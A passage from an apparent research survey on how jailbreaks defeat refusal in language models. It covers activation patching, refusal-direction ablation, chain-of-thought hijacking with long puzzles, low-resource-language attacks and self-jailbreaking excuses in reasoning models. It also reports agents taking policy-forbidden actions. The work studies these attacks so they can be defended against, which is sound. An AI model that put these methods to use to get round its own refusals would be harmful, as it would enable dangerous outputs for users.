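The tokens LOCA changed varied by layer. In layer 3 of Llama, they were mostly in the user's message. In layer 7 they weren't strongly concentrated in any part of the prompt, and by layer 15 LOCA changed end-of-prompt tokens more often, although it still changed some in the message. Gemma 2 showed a similar shift. This agrees with other studies, which found that information about harm is first present at the request and later affects refusal at the end of the prompt.

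By the middle layers, LOCA also selected almost only punctuation. This is partly because Kumar and Ahuja count all end-of-prompt tokens as punctuation, but the patches inside the user's message also fell largely on punctuation marks. A full stop or a bracket has little meaning of its own, and its activation may store information about the text before it. Researchers who measure only the last token of a request and the end of the prompt could miss a change stored at a full stop in the middle of the request.

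In the most detailed case, an AutoDAN prompt told Llama it was operating in a privileged Developer Mode and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches in layer 11 restored refusal. The first, at the token that names the assistant at the end of the prompt, strengthened a feature normally active after requests about violence, sexual content or crime. The second, at a punctuation mark in the message, weakened a feature normally active after harmless requests to write code.

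Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak both suppressed a refusal concept tied to harmful requests and made the situation resemble an ordinary coding task. The second patch accounted for much of the effect, reducing the gap between the two predictions from 0.77 to 0.04. If their interpretation is right, this one prompt weakened the refusal signal and also partly disguised the request, so no single explanation would fully account for it.

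The results for the same prompt were much less clear in layer 3, where restoring refusal took five patches. The first weakened a feature with no clear pattern, on part of the word "fabricating" in an instruction to make up answers when necessary. Others involved features for website newsletters and for harmless text about chemical companies. The model may use these features to compute the ones in layer 11, or LOCA may have found directions that happen to push the output towards refusal.

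With LOCA in general, a small set of changes that restores refusal may not be the set that the jailbreak caused. Random token matching works surprisingly well, which makes this more likely. If LOCA were undoing a specific change at a specific word, it should matter which word of the plain request supplies the replacement. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety information, so almost any of them can supply the replacement. In that case, LOCA may often work by inserting a general signal of harm at a few influential points.

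Judging by the first token also causes problems. When the plain request and the jailbreak lead to the same first word, LOCA has almost no gap to reduce and nothing to guide its search, and the scoring counts the case as a refusal even if the model goes on to comply. These cases are rare overall but common for a few types of jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja also used the HarmBench classifier to judge full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 patches. LOCA did better than the earlier methods in every layer, so its advantage doesn't depend only on the first word.

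The study doesn't compare the features that different attack types require. Its test set includes only jailbreaks that succeeded, and a few types account for many of them. So although researchers can use LOCA to look for separate mechanisms, the study doesn't show how many there are.

### A common result with different causes

Much of the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from findings that one direction works in many situations. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a defence for LLaVA 1.5 7B, which accepts images as well as text. The defence uses the direction that separates jailbroken from refused prompts. Directions from two other datasets worked almost as well, with attack success within 1.7 percentage points of the original. Directions from one category of harm also carried over to others, such as from financial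 harm to violence.

This is good evidence that the topic of the request matters little. It is weaker evidence about whether a persona and a cipher work alike, because the comparison is between datasets and topics. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) applied 33 strategies to 313 requests and found that models with similar activations on ordinary prompts tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. This doesn't settle whether one explanation fits all attacks either, because similar models could share one weakness or many.

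*JailbreakLens* argues that all seven attacks it studied share a core mechanism, making the model perceive a harmful request as safe. But its main evidence comes from the early layers, where its probes were least reliable, and the attacks differed in the late layers. Ball and colleagues also found that the attacks that most reduced perceived harmfulness were not the most successful, so this reduction can't fully explain every attack.

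The evidence for several mechanisms is strongest where researchers measured more than one signal. In Llama, DAN and CodeAttack both ended with a low refusal signal, but the harm signal was high in one and low in the other. This difference matched how the attacks responded to training, where *HARC* reduced CodeAttack the least. The evidence from unseen attacks is weaker because a probe can learn to recognise prompt styles.

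Even one attack can involve several components. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* reports that replacing one MLP's output in Llama lowered harmful compliance by 40.6 percentage points. On the same requests, the drop was 34.4 points for three attention heads and 53.1 points for the MLP and heads together. The joint drop is larger than either individual drop but well below their sum of 75 points, so the two effects partly overlap.

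Defences built on a fixed jailbreak signature have failed against attacks adapted to them, as Derya and Sunar (2026) found in *Revisiting JBShield*.

Jailbreaks seem to share a result more than a cause. Most leave the model with too little push towards refusal when it starts to answer, which is why one late correction can stop so many of them. They do this in different ways, and the differences are clearer in Llama than in Qwen. The number of distinct causes is unknown and may not match the number of named attacks, since one method can produce prompts that work in different ways.

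A direct test would be to strengthen the harm signal at the request and change nothing after it. In the example at the start, adding 3 to the disguised request's $h$ raises it from 1 to 4, so $s$ rises to 4 and the model refuses. If the jailbreak has reduced $g$ to 0.25, the same change raises $h$ from 4 to 7 but $s$ only to 1.75, and the model still complies. CodeAttack should behave like the first case and DAN like the second. If the same small increase stopped both, they would seem much less likely to work by different mechanisms.

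## Models that reason before they answer

Ordinary chat models start their answer right after the end-of-prompt tokens. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long. A refusal could arise before the chain of thought, at any point during it, or in the transition from it to the answer.

Reasoning before answering tests all four views. If a jailbreak suppresses a single refusal signal, the signal must stay low throughout the reasoning or fall at a critical point. If a jailbreak disguises the request, the disguise must still work when the model restates the request in plain words, as it often does while reasoning. If the model detects harm without acting on it, it might write that a request is illegal and then answer it anyway. The model's tendency to continue a text should also be stronger, because it has written much more of the text itself.

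Most of the studies use harmful requests without a jailbreak, because many open reasoning models answer those quite often. The studies therefore provide direct evidence of how refusal fails in these models, but only indirect evidence of how a jailbreak makes it fail.

### How much the reasoning decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, which is training on a larger model's text. A Llama 8B and a Qwen 7B learned from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 8B learned from a larger Qwen3 model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and learned to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought.

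If refusal or compliance is settled before a model starts reasoning, different chains of thought for the same request should lead to the same outcome. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers sampled five chains of thought, then five answers from each. A judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The researchers then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for each request with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a chain of thought.

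If one chain of thought always leads to refusal and another always leads to full compliance, the standard deviation of compliance is 0.5 overall and 0 within each chain, so the reasoning accounts for all the variation.

| Model | Same request | Same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

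Fixing the reasoning reduced the variation in every model, but part of the drop is a statistical effect, because five scores vary less on average than 25. If every answer had a 10% chance of full compliance whatever the reasoning, the average standard deviation would fall from about 0.28 for 25 answers to 0.17 for five, a 38% drop that matches Qwen3's. The evidence is stronger for GPT-OSS, where the variation fell by 93%, and for individual requests where some chains of thought always led to refusal and others always led to compliance.

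This experiment shows that the answer follows the reasoning, but not when the decision formed, because a chain of thought often ends by stating what the model will do. To find out when, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these all-or-nothing requests for the distilled Llama and 32 for GPT-OSS. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times. In the distilled Llama, the outcome was usually settled early, often after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS it settled gradually.

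### The weight of the first words

The researchers then gave the distilled Llama different opening sentences and let it continue each one 15 times. For a request about how to commit identity theft, the average score was 0.98 when the reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0.00 when it opened by noting that someone was asking how to do it. With the same openings, the distilled Qwen averaged 1.00 and 0.13. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited these associations from their teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

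Both openings name the crime, so disguise probably doesn't explain the result. The main difference is that the first reads like someone working on their own problem, while the second reads like an assistant considering a user's request. Most of the other openings that mention a user's request also led to refusal, although a few about needing to help someone had mixed results. This fits the fourth view best, because the text already written and the character it implies both favour one kind of continuation. However, the experiment did not measure activations, so these openings may also have changed the refusal signal.

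In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the same two distilled models and a larger Qwen 14B, each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The refusal signal was similar in the reasoning and chat models while they processed a harmful request. At the first output token, it stayed high in the chat models but fell in the reasoning models, sharply in the Llama and the Qwen 14B and much less in the Qwen 7B.

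Part of this gap probably comes from the words each kind of model starts with. The reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, while a chat model that refuses begins with the refusal. A reasoning model can therefore show a low signal at the first token and still refuse.

Changing the first token of the reasoning has a large effect. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" reduced the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen 7B model. Adding the refusal direction at that token reduced the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%, respectively.

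The researchers trained an artificial first token that encourages safe reasoning. It lowered the Llama's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 37.3% to 2.2%, but with jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, the rate fell only from 62.0% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that jailbreaks act earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful.

### Removing the refusal direction

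Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction worked less reliably and harmed performance more in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. For each model, they computed one direction from the end-of-prompt tokens and another from the reasoning tokens, and the two were generally not very similar. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, ablation raised the average score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and direction. It also lowered most scores on hard tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value.

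The weaker effect on refusal is less certain than the loss of ability. On the full set of 487 test requests, refusal rates fell from 30–93% to about 10% or less in every model. In the smaller test, unfinished answers scored 0. About 40% of GPT-OSS's attempts with the end-of-prompt direction never finished, but those that did scored highly. For that model, ablation seems to have removed refusal but damaged the reasoning.

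The choice of data may also matter. Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted requests a model refused with requests it answered, all from harmful or borderline sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the more usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests on Qwen3 14B. Ablating the resulting direction raised harmful answers from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut answers to harmless requests from 94% to 1%. A single direction can therefore control refusal in at least one reasoning model, as the first view predicts.

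One reason for the loss of ability may be that refusal and reasoning share parts of the network. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) switched off the neurons most associated with refusal in several models. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% when they switched off random neurons.

### A refusal signal that drops at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a simple probe to detect refusal from last-layer activations. Its 256 training examples came from harmful requests that ended in refusal and ordinary conversations that didn't. The researchers then applied the probe at every token of the prompt and reasoning in several open models.

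In poorly protected models, the score rose gradually and levelled off near that of well-protected models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short shrank the drop and made the models refuse more often.

*First Token Matters* finds the drop at the start of the reasoning instead, in some of the same models. Both findings can be right, because the signal may be low when the model writes "Okay", recover as the model considers the request, and fall again just before the answer. But the two studies used different measures, and neither confirms this whole sequence.

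Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores in the middle of the reasoning as an intention to refuse. But the probe was trained on examples where harm and refusal occurred together, so it may be detecting harm, or even words the model has just written. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes decisions at several points in a chain of thought, warns that activations taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the text. A high score could therefore mean only that the model has written that the request is illegal. Some drop in the score at the closing markers is also expected in a model that is about to comply.

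If the probe mainly detects harm, the result favours the third view, but with the link between recognising harm and refusing broken at the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the prompt. If the probe detects refusal, the first view fits better, because something suppresses the refusal signal just before the answer.

To find what lowers the score, the researchers took the output of each attention head at the closing markers and passed it through the probe on its own. If $\Delta h_{i,k}$ is what head $k$ in layer $i$ adds to the residual stream, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offset of the probe, the head's score is

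$$s_{i,k} = W^\top \Delta h_{i,k} + b.$$

Suppose $W = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$. A head that adds $(-1.5, 0.5)$ has a score of $-2.5$, so it pushes the model away from refusal. The score leaves out indirect effects through later layers.

A small number of attention heads, spread across the deeper layers, strongly suppressed refusal. When the researchers set the outputs of the top 3% to zero, the rate of harmful answers fell below 10% in poorly protected models. Removing the top 10% more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that level because the text could become incoherent.

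Removing these heads is more informative than adding a refusal direction, because it takes away part of the model's own computation instead of adding something from outside. The result suggests that the models could already refuse and that these heads were suppressing refusal. But removing heads may also damage the model slightly, which could by itself lead to fewer useful answers to harmful requests. Yin and colleagues add that the heads may serve other tasks, and that other components may compensate when the heads are removed.

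They used the drop to choose training data as well. For each example, they subtracted the final refusal score $I'$ from the highest score during the reasoning, $I$:

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'.$$

An example that goes from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7 and is a better candidate than one that goes from 0.9 to 0.8. The researchers trained the two small distilled models on the 700 highest-scoring examples from a set of 40,000. On plain harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen. Training on the full set lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively. On adversarial prompts, the rate fell from 19.0% in the Llama and 38.0% in the Qwen to 6.0% in both.

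The small number of examples needed supports the idea that the models hadn't lost the ability to refuse. It is weaker evidence that an example's usefulness depends on the size of the drop, because a small set may work well however researchers choose it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, a model refused over 95% of harmful requests after reasoning training that included as few as 50 randomly chosen safety examples.

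### Separating the text from the activations

A steering vector can change the answer directly or by changing the reasoning that precedes it. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in the distilled Llama 8B. They started with 100 harmful requests that the model refused and computed a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. They steered against that direction while keeping the original reasoning, removing it, or letting the model write it again. In a final test, they kept the new reasoning but turned steering off for the answer.

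| Reasoning text | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Steering usually failed to change the answer when the original reasoning, which had led to refusals, was left in place. A direction taken from the end of the reasoning worked only slightly more often, 43% of the time. The rewritten text produced compliance about half the time even without steering. The researchers conclude that the text and the activations together maintain refusal.

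The two overlap because the text can affect the answer only through the activations it produces. "Jointly" here means that steering didn't cancel all of the text's effect. The model can also still use the request itself when it answers, which may explain why the rewritten text failed about half the time on its own.

The 70% figure lacks a comparison run with the reasoning removed and no steering, so some of the rise could come from removing the reasoning alone. That seems unlikely to explain much, since Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. The rates are from the layers where steering was most effective, and the judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test answers. The difference between 39% and 43% therefore means little, but judging errors are far too few to explain the difference between 39% and 94%.

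These results count against the simplest version of the first view, because pushing along the refusal direction was often not enough. The fourth view explains them better. Once the model has written a case for refusing or for helping, it tends to give an answer that fits that case.

The reasoning text may also follow a decision the model has already made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this in reasoning models choosing whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. Before the first reasoning token, a probe could predict the choice with an AUC above 90%. Steering along the direction of that choice changed it in up to 79% of cases, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. If refusal works the same way, steering may change the decision first and the reasoning text afterward. The 48% compliance without steering shows that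 the text still has some influence.

The reasoning studied in *Self-Jailbreaking* seems to have such an influence too. The paper examined models that invent excuses for a harmful request, such as assuming that the user is a security professional. In 102 labelled cases from s1.1, a 7B model, the harmfulness score fell by an average of 2.9 over the sentence with the excuse. When the researchers had the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, the score changed by only 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction after the excuse restored many refusals.

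This favours the second view, except that here the model writes the disguise itself. But when the researchers asked directly, the models they tested still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, and in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases the model had already noted the harm in its reasoning. The excuse may therefore make the harm affect the answer less, even though the model still recognises it, which is close to the third view.

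### Empty reasoning and very long reasoning

Some models, such as Qwen3, let users switch reasoning off. Qwen3 then receives an empty pair of thinking markers and answers immediately. Yan and colleagues found that this made four Qwen3 models safer. The models gave harmful answers to 7.4% to 15.4% of harmful requests with reasoning off, compared with 14.1% to 23.1% with it on.

In Qwen3 4B, harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart with reasoning on or off. Upcoming refusals and upcoming compliance were clearly separate only with reasoning off, around the empty markers. They overlapped with reasoning on, although the researchers averaged over all reasoning tokens and could have missed a brief signal. This pattern fits the third view, because the model represents the harm in both modes but the link to refusal is clearer with reasoning off.

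They also found attention heads, mostly in the lower layers, that attend strongly to the empty span when the model begins its answer. In thinking mode, one of these heads attended instead to the token that names the assistant. Removing the heads lowered the refusal score more than removing random heads, so these heads seem to support refusal. However, the score came from a probe, not from the model's answers. The comparison between modes is also uneven because the first token in thinking mode probably begins the reasoning, not the answer.

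Very long reasoning can weaken a model's refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* describes a jailbreak that makes a model work on a harmless puzzle for a long time before it answers the harmful request. In Qwen3 14B, the refusal signal in the late layers weakened as the puzzle reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but it changed little for harmless requests. Attention to the harmful words also fell relative to attention to the puzzle.

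This result favours the first view and resembles what optimised suffixes do to attention. When the researchers removed some of the heads whose attention to the request had dropped most, the refusal signal weakened more than when they removed random heads. These heads evidently help maintain the signal, but the test doesn't show that the jailbreak works through them. Restoring their original attention during the jailbreak would be a better test of that.

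### Distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning

Much of this evidence comes from the same two small models, the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They learned by imitating about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, and their developer documents no separate safety training. In these models, an opening sentence may therefore trigger a familiar kind of refusal or compliance without much deliberation.

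Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the answer its reasoning leads to, which may give the rest of the reasoning more influence on the answer. The gradual change in GPT-OSS fits this idea. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that GPT-OSS is also larger than the distilled models, so they can't attribute the difference to training alone. GPT-OSS was also explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, which may matter more than reinforcement learning in general.

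The late drop in the refusal signal also depends on the model. Yin and colleagues found little or no drop in Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which were both trained with reinforcement learning and were among the better-protected models. The drop is therefore probably not a general feature of reasoning, and removing the same kind of heads would probably not help in well-protected models.

Other failures do occur in models trained by reinforcement learning. *Self-Jailbreaking* found that two models whose reasoning training used only reinforcement learning invented excuses, so the behaviour doesn't require imitating a teacher. However, the measurements of perceived harm come mainly from s1.1, which learned from 1,000 worked examples. The refusal signal weakened during long puzzles in both GPT-OSS and Qwen3.

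The puzzle jailbreak also worked on four commercial models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the model. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so the same prompts may have worked on them for a different reason.

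## Whether the findings hold in other models, languages and settings

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Researchers usually give these models a single short request in English, without a long conversation or task around it. A few experiments used models with about 70 billion parameters, and only Anthropic examined the internals of a commercial model.

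There is a lot of evidence that models have a refusal direction. The evidence is mixed on whether a direction found in one language or model also works in another. There is little evidence on whether jailbreaks act on the direction in the same way across models and languages, because most studies of new models and languages use plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

### From one model to another

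Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested, and later studies found one in reasoning models too. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports one in LLaDA 8B, which fills in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (December 2026) reports that steering can control refusal in four newer open-weight model families.

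Researchers can't simply copy a vector from one model to another, because the two models' activations may have different lengths. Even if the lengths match, the same coordinate can carry different information, because each network develops its own coordinates in training. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) therefore computes refusal directions separately for each model. To move an intervention between models, it uses a learned map and recalibrates the strength.

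In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors translated through such a map scored only 5.6 points lower on a measure of faithfulness than vectors computed in the model itself. This suggests that models arrange many ideas similarly, but the vectors were for general concepts, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of refusal.

Jailbreaks could still work differently in two models with similar refusal directions. For example, *HARC* found different patterns of harm and refusal signals in Llama and Qwen under the same DAN prompts.

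### One direction in fourteen languages

The main study of other languages is *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English requests into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They tested models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and focused most closely on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

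Without any intervention, those three models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of 572 harmful requests in English and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba. Compliance rates in most other languages were much closer to those in English, though Llama 3.1 8B's rate in Korean was 29.2%.

Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a direction reduced compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced it to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

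The researchers explain the transfer by showing that the directions from different languages are roughly parallel near the layer where they work best. Their method probably makes the directions more alike, because before computing each one they dropped harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse in that language. The directions therefore describe what refusals have in common across languages and don't show how the model represents the requests it fails to refuse.

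The direction extracted from Yoruba was also an exception. It transferred poorly to other languages in Llama and Qwen, and somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

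If a model already complies 92% of the time, ablation can't raise compliance by much. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each direction used up,

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}},$$

where $c$ is the compliance rate. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 gives 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

The English and Belarusian directions mostly scored between 0.56 and 1, although the Belarusian direction scored only 0.13 on Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions scored near or below zero on both Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably control refusal in any language.

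That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 72% ($\Delta$ = 0.63). The values for Bashkir and Tajik as targets are also less certain than the others. The model initially refused only 8% to 12% of requests in those languages, so a small change in compliance changes $\Delta$ a lot.

Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse many requests in these languages when something activates the refusal signal, but the requests usually don't activate it on their own.

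### Why translated requests still get through

Wang and colleagues think translated requests get through because the model doesn't separate harmful from harmless requests well enough in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the other group, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The score is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table compares average scores with compliance in Llama 3.1 8B.

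| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% |
| Korean | 0.253 | 29.2% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% |

English has the best separation score and the lowest compliance, but the other languages don't fit this pattern. Yoruba has the second-best score and by far the highest compliance. The researchers attribute this to compact groups that are still poorly separated, which means the score isn't a good measure of separation.

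Their plots give better support, because the harmful requests that the model answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. The researchers took the average difference between the model's internal representations of answered and refused harmful requests, and subtracted it from those of the answered ones. Compliance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language. Some groups of answered requests were tiny. Gemma, for example, had answered only about eight of the German ones.

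Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, dispute the explanation. They extended the data to 23 languages and tested similar versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages common on the web, but 43.9% in six that are rare there: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

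They computed one direction from the ten common languages and used it to score requests in all 23. It still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages, in most cases with an AUC above 0.85, but harmful requests scored lower there than in the common languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals. The rare languages needed a larger amount of it, and even with that, some requests got an answer.

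The two sets of measurements can both be right, because a silhouette score depends on distances in every direction. Suppose prompts in the same group are typically 10 units apart, mostly because of their topics, and the two groups differ by 5 units along one other direction. The distance between prompts in different groups is then $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2$, and the silhouette score is only about 0.11. A probe that uses only that one direction could still separate the groups perfectly.

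Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it, as in the third view. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this. They took the direction from the last token of the prompt, and ablating it stops refusals, so it may represent refusal as much as harm. The harmful and harmless requests also come from different collections, so a high AUC could partly reflect differences in topic. The study does show that the signal is weaker in rare languages but still present.

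This suggests a simple fix, adjusting the threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the common languages, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, and used it to decide when to add or remove the direction. In the rare languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points without intervention to 54.5.

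None of these findings cover a roleplay or an optimised suffix written in another language. However, *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, separates harm detection from refusal by type of attack.

### Inside a production model

Among commercial models, the most detailed evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is older and fairly small. That evidence includes the hidden-word jailbreak that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced step by step, and Anthropic's November 2025 study of multiple-choice questions.

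In the second study, the researchers wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm. Claude answered all the questions correctly without the statement and 48.1% correctly with it. It often picked the wrong letter instead of declining to answer, and a search for refusal phrases would count those wrong answers as compliance.

Claude still seemed to represent which option was correct. A feature that normally marks correct answers was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases, even with the harmful statement. The error arose in the attention heads that normally copy the correct letter forward.

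A head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. Both vectors are sums of features, so the attention score can be split into contributions from pairs of features:

$$q_j \cdot k_i = \sum_{a,b} f_a(j)\, g_b(i)\, w_{ab}.$$

Here $f_a(j)$ is the activity of feature $a$ at the current token, $g_b(i)$ is the activity of feature $b$ at the earlier token, and $w_{ab}$ determines how the head combines them. A positive $w_{ab}$ increases attention to the earlier token and a negative one reduces it.

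Normally, a feature for "an answer is needed" in the query combines with the "correct answer" feature in the key, and attention goes to the correct option. The harmful statement also activates a refusal feature in the query, which is usually active when Claude declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature reduces attention to positions whose keys contain harm-detection features.

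Suppose the correct option has a score of 3 and the wrong one has 0. The softmax then gives the correct option 95% of the attention. If the harm features lower the correct option's score by 4 and the wrong one's by 0.5, the scores become $-1$ and $-0.5$, and the correct option gets only 38%.

The observed accuracy was close to 50%, so the mechanism seems to scramble the choice more than it reliably selects the wrong answer.

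When the researchers suppressed the single refusal feature, accuracy returned to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well. The harm features were harder to control. Weakening one on the correct option didn't consistently help, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suspect that harm detection is spread over more features and layers than refusal.

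The base model answered every question correctly with the harmful statement in place, so the behaviour appeared after pretraining. It is unclear whether later training created the mechanism or used one that already existed.

This is good evidence that one refusal feature can have a large effect in a production model. The study shows how refusal affects an answer, but it included no jailbreak that defeats refusal.

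The results may not carry over to written answers either. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared written answers with another format in open models. In written answers, steering against refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. Anthropic describes its results as preliminary.

### Agents that use tools

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words, and jailbreak text may stay in its context while it works. Wang, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (September 2026), using eight open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They built 192 simulated office tasks, each with a legitimate job and an extra request that the written policy forbids. In one, a records clerk has to compile a report on aircraft defects and is also asked to mark a defect as deferred before the required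 signature arrives.

The researchers paused each agent partway through its task, before it took the forbidden action. They either kept the jailbreak text in the context or replaced it with neutral text, then added either a neutral reminder or a reminder to check for harm and permissions. "Later" behaviour in this study therefore means behaviour during the rest of the same task.

The paper's main results combine runs with and without the jailbreak text, but its appendix reports them separately. The table below gives the share of cases in which the agent took the forbidden action regardless of which reminder it received.

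| Model | Jailbreak text kept | Neutral text instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.6% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The jailbreak text clearly made this outcome more common in only two models. Qwen3 14B usually took the forbidden action with or without the text, so the text doesn't explain its high rate. In the other models, the text may not have worked as a jailbreak.

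The researchers patched last-token activations from runs with the safety reminder into runs with the neutral one to see where the safety reminder takes effect. The next-token scores changed most when they patched the last few layers, at 96% to 98% of the network's depth, which they call a late-commit pattern. But a patch just before the output replaces nearly everything that determines the next token, so it should have a large effect wherever the decision was made. Patching these late layers also changed the agent's next tool call more often than patching halfway through the network did, possibly for the same reason.

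These patches test the safety reminder rather than the jailbreak, so comparing the two contexts is more relevant. In six of the eight models, the reminder changed the next-token scores less when the jailbreak text was present. Four of those six are the Qwen models, in which the jailbreak text didn't make persistent unsafe actions more common, so a weaker response to the reminder doesn't always lead to worse behaviour.

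In long tasks, some systems compress the context into a smaller set of vectors, which can change how the model receives its instructions. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B refused less under compression, and that steering could recover much of the lost refusal. Steering every prompt also made Llama 2 refuse many harmless requests, but steering only selected prompts avoided this.

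### Harm that depends on the physical situation

The harmful requests in most studies use words such as "bomb" or "steal". A household robot could also receive an instruction like "microwave an egg", which sounds harmless but can cause an explosion. In July 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues asked in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* whether models represent the two kinds of danger in the same way. They call both kinds jailbreaks, but the instructions are plain requests with no attack text.

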